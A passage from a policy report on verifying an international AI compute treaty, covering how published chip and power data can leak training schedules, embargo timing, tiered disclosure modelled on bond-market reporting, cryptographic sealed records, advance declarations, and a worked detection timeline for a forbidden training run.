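Daley warns that a series of totals could reveal the rhythm of a laboratory's experiments, even if each total looks harmless. For example, suppose the secretariat publishes the number of chips in use nationwide each week, in thousands, and Company B's own use stays at 25.

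| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In use nationwide | 80 | 80 | 93 | 93 | 93 | 80 |
| Left after B subtracts its own | 55 | 55 | 68 | 68 | 68 | 55 |

The remainder rises by 13 in week 3. Company C has only 10, so A must have started something that week, and it probably finished at the end of week 5. B could not have learned this from a single total or a quarterly average.

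B would not know what A was doing. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports that most of OpenAI's computing power in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs or serving users. In 2025 it was split about evenly between research and serving users. A three-week rise could therefore come from a set of experiments or a popular new product. A competitor that also followed A's job advertisements, publications and chip deliveries would have a better idea, and Daley expects analysts to combine sources in this way.

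Daley is also concerned that governments and companies keep data while methods of analysis improve. A government that had handed over power logs with 20 readings a second in 2024 might have thought they showed only how much electricity its data centres used. But if the simulated results in the electricity research from autumn 2026 hold for real sites, anyone with those logs could by then work out when the government had been training models.

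Coarsening at the meter protects against this better than an embargo does, because the detail never leaves the site. Under an embargo, the full record stays in an archive, where spies may steal it or analysts may return to it with better tools. Daley proposes limiting how long the secretariat keeps data and giving the inspected country evidence to check what the secretariat has kept. But deleting old records would weaken detection, because the secretariat could not recheck them when its methods improved.

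It is uncertain how much a series would leak in practice. Daley cites recent work that measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but adds that it does not show how a whole monitoring system would hold up against a hostile state. No rule for the secretariat could limit what intelligence services learn from other sources.

### What is worth hiding

| Information | Can outsiders get it now? | What blurring would protect |
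|---|---|---|
| Location, owner and rough power of the largest sites | Usually, in the United States | Almost nothing |
| Yearly capacity of leading developers | Yes, as estimates | Little |
| Sites below about 10 megawatts | Rarely | Location and size |
| Which customers use a site | Often not | Business deals and military use |
| Changes in chip use from hour to hour | No | Timing of training and experiments |
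| A country's total spare capacity | No | How fast it could start an emergency project |

For the first two rows, blurring makes a secretariat's work harder and hides almost nothing from rivals. OpenAI, for example, has disclosed that its computing fleet used about 0.2 gigawatts of power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Official statistics handle such cases with waivers, described in sdcTools, by which a company lets a statistical office publish a total that could reveal its data. European trade statistics go further and protect only companies that ask for it, which has drawn few serious complaints.

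The amount of public information varies by country, however. Most of the sites in Epoch AI's catalogue are American, partly because American local governments often put permits online. Publishing every large site's location and power under a treaty would therefore reveal more about China than about the United States, and Chinese negotiators could reasonably ask for something in return.

Spare capacity is sensitive even as a single national figure. If the hypothetical country reported that 60 per cent of its 412,480 H100-equivalents were in use, readers would know that about 165,000 were free. At 16-bit precision and 40 per cent utilisation, those chips could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 18 days without interrupting any existing work. Adding more companies to the total would not help, because the sensitive information is about the country, not any one company. Publishing installed capacity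 without the share in use would protect that information and still provide the figure a chip balance needs.

### How long does a secret last?

An embargo works only for secrets that lose their value. For commercial AI, one rough measure of how fast that happens is how long open-weight models, which anyone can download, take to match the best closed ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several estimates. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports another from the UK's AI Security Institute. *How far behind are open models* compares results on 17 tests.

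| What was compared | Lag of open models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, October 2025 | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Cyber skills, August 2026 | 4 to 7 months | Semafor |
| Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly, September 2026 | 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Cyber skills, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Tests with public questions | 4 to 6 months | *How far behind are open models* |
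| Tests with private questions | 8 to 10 months | *How far behind are open models* |

The later figures are mostly higher, but they come from different tests, so they don't show that the gap is widening. Developers may also tune models to questions they have seen, which would make the private tests a better guide. All the estimates of the lead fall between three and ten months.

The lag imperfectly measures how long a secret stays valuable. It starts when a closed model is released, and rivals can then study that model's answers, which they cannot do during training. However, another closed developer may catch up well before the open models do.

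News of a training run loses most of its value when the model is released, which is 150 days after the run began if training takes 90 days and testing 60. The amount of computation the run used may interest rivals for another three to ten months, until they can match the result. That is roughly 8 to 15 months after the run began. Capacity figures also age quickly. Epoch AI found that the record for computing power at a single site doubles every seven months, so last year's record is about 30 per cent of this year's. A competitor can still estimate the current figure from an old one if growth has been steady.

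To keep every run secret for 150 days, an embargo must cover a run that starts on the last day of a reporting interval. With 30 days for filing and processing, the embargo must last 120 days. The worst detection delay with quarterly reports is therefore 90 + 30 + 120 = 240 days. Weekly reports with three days of processing and a 147-day embargo guarantee companies the same secrecy but cut the worst delay to 157 days. Long reporting intervals slow detection without adding to guaranteed secrecy. Even the faster timetable is far too slow to stop a 90-day run, which requires a warning by day 76.

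Military sites don't fit this timetable. The number of chips inside one does go out of date. Epoch AI finds that each new generation of Nvidia chips makes up most of the company's installed computing power within three years. But the building and its power supply may last for decades, and an enemy could use the site's location and power capacity to choose targets throughout that time, so a six-month embargo would protect neither. The government would have to keep the exact figures from its rivals permanently or accept that they will know them. If its armed forces rent space in a commercial data centre, the building may already be public knowledge, but the tenant's identity is secret and stays sensitive for as long as the forces are there.

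## Can the alarm be immediate while the published figures stay late and coarse?

A treaty can alert governments to a training run within days while keeping it secret from the public for 150 days and then publishing only a rough figure. The test-ban organisation also treats its audiences differently. Several designs separate the alarm from the public release in this way. Each has a weakness that a suspicious government would notice, but some make up for the weaknesses of others.

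### A private alarm and a slow public table

In the simplest design, the secretariat receives detailed readings every day and compares them with the treaty's limits. If a site crosses a limit, it alerts member governments, while the public waits for a quarterly total. The alarm does not have to be instant. Baker and colleagues estimate that making most checks several times faster raises their cost by about the same factor, and saving a few hours achieves little if the political discussion takes days.

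Rival governments may refuse to hand over the readings. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes how hard it can be to find an auditor that all sides trust. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes a data centre that the rivals verify together. Operators would send it protected records, and a program that both sides had read would compare them with the limit. Governments would receive only the result. Harack and colleagues think a few years of serious effort could make this work. The UN board is more cautious about the privacy features in today's chips, which it considers unlikely to withstand every attack by a state.

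Governments would then receive an alarm without seeing the evidence for it. They could at least test whether the system misses violations by feeding it invented records of forbidden runs. A system that missed one violation in ten would pass 30 such tests in a row only about 4 per cent of the time. An alarm should start an investigation rather than settle the matter, since the accused government will probably deny the violation.

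Baker and colleagues suggest that a compliance test could give only a yes or no, because longer outputs could leak algorithms or training data. A hundred sites giving one answer a day would release less than five kilobytes in a year, far too little to contain a large model. But a single "yes" can reveal that a company has started training, which may be the secret it most wants to keep.

The simulated power detector raised three false alarms in 2,000 days of honest operation. At that rate, 100 sites would produce about 55 false alarms a year. If each one went straight to rival governments, those governments would learn something about an honest operator's work about once a week, and the operator might have to reveal more to show that the alarm was false.

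The secretariat can reduce this leak by asking the host government for an explanation before telling anyone else. If nine in ten false alarms were resolved at that step, rivals would hear of five or six a year. A cheating government could use this private step to stall, so the treaty would need a fixed deadline, such as 48 hours.

### A capped figure now and the exact one later

The American bond market already releases data in two stages. Dealers report their trades to TRACE, a system run by the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. FINRA's *TRACE Reporting Timeframes* and FINRA's *7730. Trade Reporting and Compliance Engine (TRACE)* set out the rules for corporate bonds:

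| What FINRA releases | When |
|---|---|
| Each trade, with its size capped | As soon as the dealer reports it, at most 15 minutes after the trade |
| Total volume, without caps | Daily |
| The full size of each trade, without the dealer's identity | After at least six months |
| Full records with a code in place of each dealer's name, for universities only | After at least three years |

The cap on published trade sizes is $5 million for safer bonds and $1 million for riskier ones. A $40 million trade in a safer bond therefore appears within minutes as "5MM+", and FINRA publishes the exact size later. It delays the full sizes because traders might use them to work out one another's positions or strategies. The SEC's *Order Granting Approval of Proposed Rule Change to Reduce the Delay Period* cut the delay from the original 18 months to six.

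Jacobsen and Venkataraman (2023), in *Receiving Investors in the Block Market for Corporate Bonds*, measured the effect of prompt reports by studying 205,104 trades of more than $15 million each. In these trades, a dealer typically took on a large position and then passed it to three or four other investors. Investors who dealt after the report came out got prices 0.05 to 0.11 per cent better than those who dealt before it, a gain of $4,500 to $9,900 on an average trade of $9 million. The reports hid the exact size of these trades because all of them were above the caps, but prompt reporting was still valuable.

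Dealers lost some profit but did not leave the market. Between 2003 and 2006, FINRA shortened the reporting deadline from 75 minutes to 15, and dealers responded by selling faster. They still sold about a fifth of a position before reporting it, and took longer to report the most difficult trades. AI operators would probably do the same, filing routine records early and sensitive ones at the deadline. A secretariat should therefore plan around the deadline rather than the average filing time.

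Evidence on the wider effects of TRACE is mixed. *Market Transparency, Liquidity Externalities, and Institutional Trading Costs in Corporate Bonds* (2005) estimated that public reporting cut large investors' trading costs by about half. *The Effects of Mandatory Transparency in Financial Market Design* found that costs in riskier bonds fell by 22.9 per cent, but trading activity in them fell by 71.1 per cent. Meli, of Barclays, found that transparency made large trades in European bonds more expensive. These results concern disclosure in general and do not isolate the effect of the size cap.

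The rules have also been difficult to tighten. In September 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved a one-minute deadline for fully electronic trades, but FINRA never put it into effect. Dealers objected that some trades, such as a single order split among thousands of client accounts, were too complicated to report that quickly. The SEC's *Order Approving a Proposed Rule Change to Amend FINRA Rule 6730* (2025) restored the 15-minute limit, even though about 83 per cent of the affected trades already arrived within a minute. There was also pressure for longer delays. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 19-12* discussed a trial with higher caps and a 48-hour delay for the largest trades.

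A treaty secretariat could copy the two stages but would have to choose its caps differently. TRACE hides differences among the largest trades because those are the sensitive ones, but under an AI treaty, governments most need to know about the largest runs. A label such as "more than 10^25 FLOP" is useful as an alarm only if different treaty rules apply above 10^25 FLOP.

### Putting the edges where the rules change

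The right edges depend on the treaty. Alongside each proposal's ban, Koopmanschap and Barten list any lower limit at which regulation starts:

| Proposal | Regulated above | Banned above | Status of a 10^26 FLOP run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 | 10^24 | Banned |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | None listed | 10^25 | Banned |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^25 | 10^27 | Regulated |
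| Aguirre | 10^25 | 10^27 | Regulated |

Under either of the last two, a secretariat needs only three bands: below 10^25, from 10^25 to 10^27, and above 10^27. The middle band spans a factor of 100, so it reveals very little about a company's run but still shows which rules apply. Bands for chip counts can also follow the plans' regulatory thresholds. Miotti's plan starts to regulate computing speed at 10^17 operations a second, or about 100 H100s at full 16-bit speed, and Aguirre's starts at 10^18, or about 1,000 H100s.

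Operators would have an incentive to stay just below a threshold, where measurement errors matter most. Suppose the secretariat can estimate the size of a run with a standard error of 20 per cent. To catch 95 per cent of runs that reach exactly 10^25 FLOP, it has to set its alarm at 6.7 × 10^24. A run of 8 × 10^24, though legitimately below the threshold, would then trigger the alarm about four times in five. Operators planning a run of that size could avoid this by declaring it anyway.

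The secretariat would also have to move the edges as training methods improve, and moving them leaks information. Suppose it first reports a run as below 10^25 and later, with new edges, as above 3 × 10^24. Readers can then place the run between those two figures. The secretariat could avoid this by applying new edges only to new runs.

### A sealed record that nobody can rewrite

If an exact figure will stay hidden for six months, other governments need to know that nobody will change it in the meantime. Operators can guarantee this with a cryptographic hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a record. The same record always gives the same code, but changing one digit gives a completely different one, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the code to the record.

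Suppose the provincial data centre carries out a forbidden run of 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP in March. Its operator writes a truthful record, adds a secret random number and deposits only the fingerprint. By September the operator wants to present a record of a lawful run instead. The codes below are invented, and real ones are much longer.

| | Size of run | Random number | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
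| Deposited in March | Hidden | Hidden | 7C1E |
| True record, opened in September | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 58213 | 7C1E |
| Altered record | 8.2 × 10^23 FLOP | 58213 | E09B |

The altered record does not match the deposit, so the secretariat rejects it. Finding a false record that matches a 256-bit fingerprint would take about 10^77 attempts by trial and error. Without the random number, a rival could discover the operator's figures by calculating the fingerprints of all plausible figures and seeing which one matched.

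The fingerprint does not show that the record was true. If the operator had written 8.2 × 10^23 in March and deposited its fingerprint, E09B, the false record would still match in September. The fingerprint does prevent the operator from changing the lie to fit new evidence, but the secretariat still needs something to compare the record with, such as power readings or an inspection.

The idea comes from nuclear arms control. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten) applies it to North Korea, which might fear that a full list of its nuclear sites would serve as a target list. A grid divides the country into 151,200 points, and each point gets its own digital fingerprint whether or not it contains a site. The fingerprints are combined in pairs, and the results are combined again, until a single code covers the whole country.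 North Korea could publish that code at the start of talks, then reveal its entries one location at a time. If American intelligence suspected another place, North Korea could prove whether that place was in its declaration without revealing the rest.

A country with 31 data centres could use the same structure. To open one site's record, it would need to supply only five other fingerprints, not the other sites' data. If each period's deposit also included the fingerprint of the previous deposit, the country could not later replace part of its history.

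Because rivals may distrust each other's cryptography, *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry, 2025) combines American and Russian hash functions so that the records stay safe as long as one of the functions does. The combination also helps if one function grows weak with age. Researchers have already produced two different documents with the same fingerprint under SHA-1, an older American standard. Perry's system tracks individual warheads, and its developers showed a prototype to the US State Department in 2023. UNIDIR's *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025) describes a similar plan for missile silos, in which public random numbers would determine which empty silos a country has to show to satellites.

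*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that would stop the operator of an AI data centre from choosing what to record. Devices on the cables into and out of the data centre would fingerprint all the traffic. The inspecting side would receive only the fingerprints, and the operator could watch the line to confirm that nothing else was leaving. Inspectors could later pick fingerprints at random and have a secure facility check the data behind them. If one record in 1,000 was false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one. If one in 10,000 was false, inspectors would need about 32,000 checks for the same chance.

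The devices exist only as a design, and they would not stop a secret run. They are meant to make it infeasible to get the results out through the cables, but a violator could still use the model inside the building or carry it out on a disk. Cankaya and colleagues assume that the site is also physically monitored to prevent results from leaving by other routes.

Fingerprints also require the operator to keep the original data, which may include medical records or classified intelligence. Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to limit the risk:

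- Exempt organisations that own only small amounts of data.
- Let larger customers store their own logs.
- Keep data encrypted, in the owner's country.
- Keep only a random sample, which the inspecting side chooses from the fingerprints without seeing the data.
- Delete data after a short time, perhaps days, if checks find no discrepancy.

Storing the records would add an estimated 0.01 per cent or less to the cost of running a large model, so the main obstacle to keeping them is privacy. If operators delete records after a few days, they cannot open them when a six-month embargo ends. The treaty could let operators delete customers' data quickly but require them to keep the log of what each chip was doing.

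A sealed record gives governments no warning until someone opens it. Opening some records early, at random, can give them earlier warning. Suppose that each week the secretariat opens the latest records of three of a country's 31 sites, chosen at random, and leaves the rest sealed. If it can check the opened records against power readings, it has a 64 per cent chance of examining any particular site within ten weeks, early enough to stop a 90-day run. With ten sites a week, the chance is 98 per cent.

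### Declaring a run before it starts

A declaration filed in advance gives the most warning. The UN board describes a system in which developers notify their government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the company supplying the chips confirms the notice before granting access. In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the secretariat could also ask for copies of the model during an approved training run and order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities.

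Cheats will not declare their training runs, and the check by chip suppliers fails if a company trains in its own data centre. Declarations are still useful because they narrow the search. At a data centre that does a lot of lawful training, the secretariat can ignore activity that matches a declaration and investigate the rest.

Honest companies worry instead that a declaration reveals their plans to rivals before a run begins. They could deposit a fingerprint of the declaration in place of the text. If the secretariat's instruments then detected a large run, the operator would disclose the declaration and use the fingerprint to show that it had existed beforehand. A government that wants early notice of its rival's runs, as in Daley's proposal, would not accept this because it would need to read the text in advance.

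*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes proposals for special chips that would start a training run only after all the required parties had signed it cryptographically. This lock would prevent undeclared runs on those chips, so no alarm would be needed there. But it would also let a rival government veto lawful work. The UN board reports that the most optimistic experts expect hardware-based verification between states to take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while others think it is impossible.

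### Ending an embargo early

A fixed embargo protects honest and dishonest operators equally, so the treaty could end it early for a site when evidence of a violation there reaches a defined level. Baker and colleagues list increasingly forceful responses to ambiguous findings, and these responses could serve as the levels. The right-hand column below adds who might see the data at each level.

| Situation | Response | Who sees the site's data |
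|---|---|---|
| A reading looks odd | Ask for an explanation | Secretariat only |
| The explanation does not fit | Take more samples, interview staff and run new tests | Secretariat only |
| Doubt remains | Get more detailed test results and let more people examine the records | Named experts from other governments |
| A serious violation may be under way | Demand that some or all of the chips be switched off during the investigation | All member governments |
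| Inspectors confirm a violation | Apply penalties | Member governments, then the public |

The pause is reserved for emergencies because it could be very expensive for an innocent operator. Baker and colleagues also consider partial penalties for unresolved cases, so that a country cannot split a large violation into small, ambiguous ones.

The treaty has to settle in advance who decides when a level has been reached. If the accused government can block the decision, the embargo will never end early. If the accuser alone can decide, it can use accusations to obtain secrets. A numerical rule avoids both problems. For example, the secretariat could open a site's records to experts whenever the site uses 20 per cent more energy than its declared work requires for three days in a row.

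If the secretariat releases one data centre's records in April and everyone else's in September, readers will assume that the operator is under suspicion, even if the records turn out to be harmless. The secretariat can weaken that inference by also releasing some records early at random. If it made five random releases for each one prompted by evidence, only one in six early releases would reflect real suspicion. The operators chosen at random would lose their embargo through no fault of their own, so the random releases should go to governments and not the public. Random releases can disguise the reason only until inspectors arrive or chips are shut down, because those steps will reveal the suspicion to everyone involved.

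### One run, three audiences

The following example combines these designs under a treaty that bans runs above 10^27 FLOP and requires operators to deposit sealed declarations a week before any run above 10^25. The secretariat's estimates have the 20 per cent error assumed above, so it sets its alarm at 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Inspectors give 120 hours' notice and stay for 24 hours, as under the chemical weapons rules. On 1 March, a data centre with power meters secretly starts a run of 10^26 FLOP, using 32,500 H100s for 90 days.

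| Date | Day of run | Secretariat | Other governments | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 February | −7 | Receives no declaration from the site | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 March | 0 | Sees power rise by 39 megawatts | Nothing | Nothing |
| 8 March | 7 | Finds that the run has passed the alarm level; gives the host government 48 hours to explain | Nothing | Nothing |
| 10 March | 9 | Hears that the chips are serving a chatbot, which does not fit the power readings | An alert with the site and the limit | Nothing |
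| 12 March | 11 | Opens the site's records, which match their fingerprints but list only chatbot traffic | Experts see the records and readings; governments request an inspection | Nothing |
| 18 March | 17 | Inspectors confirm a training run | The inspectors' findings | Nothing |
| 24 March | 23 | Confirms that the host has stopped the run | Confirmation | The country, the violation and the band, 10^25 to 10^27 |
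| 30 April | 60 | Publishes first-quarter totals | Exact national figures | A rounded chip total, which the run did not affect |
| 30 September | 213 | Publishes the site's records | Already have them | The exact size and dates of the run |

The host stops the run 53 days before the last useful date for a warning. When it is stopped, the operator has completed 26 per cent of the run, or 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and may have saved copies of the partly trained model. The public learns of the violation two weeks after governments do, which gives governments time to negotiate in private but does not delay their response.

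If the operator had declared the run, the secretariat would have asked on 8 March to see the sealed declaration and would have sent no alert. Rival governments and the public would have learned the details on 30 September, 213 days after the run started and well beyond the 150 days for which news of a run is most sensitive.

The timetable relies on meters at the site and a host government that admits inspectors and obeys the order to stop. An unregistered site would provide no readings on 1 March, and the first alarm might come from an electricity company months later. A host that refused the inspection on 12 March would confirm other governments' suspicions, but the run would continue while they decided how to respond.

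A much larger data centre could also finish the run before the process is complete. At the theoretical speed of the largest known site, the same run would take 19 hours and end on 2 March, six days before the secretariat's first question in this example. Faster readings would not help much, because the 48 hours allowed for an explanation is already longer than the run. For sites of that size, the treaty would need to require approval before a run starts, enforced by inspectors or a lock on the chips.
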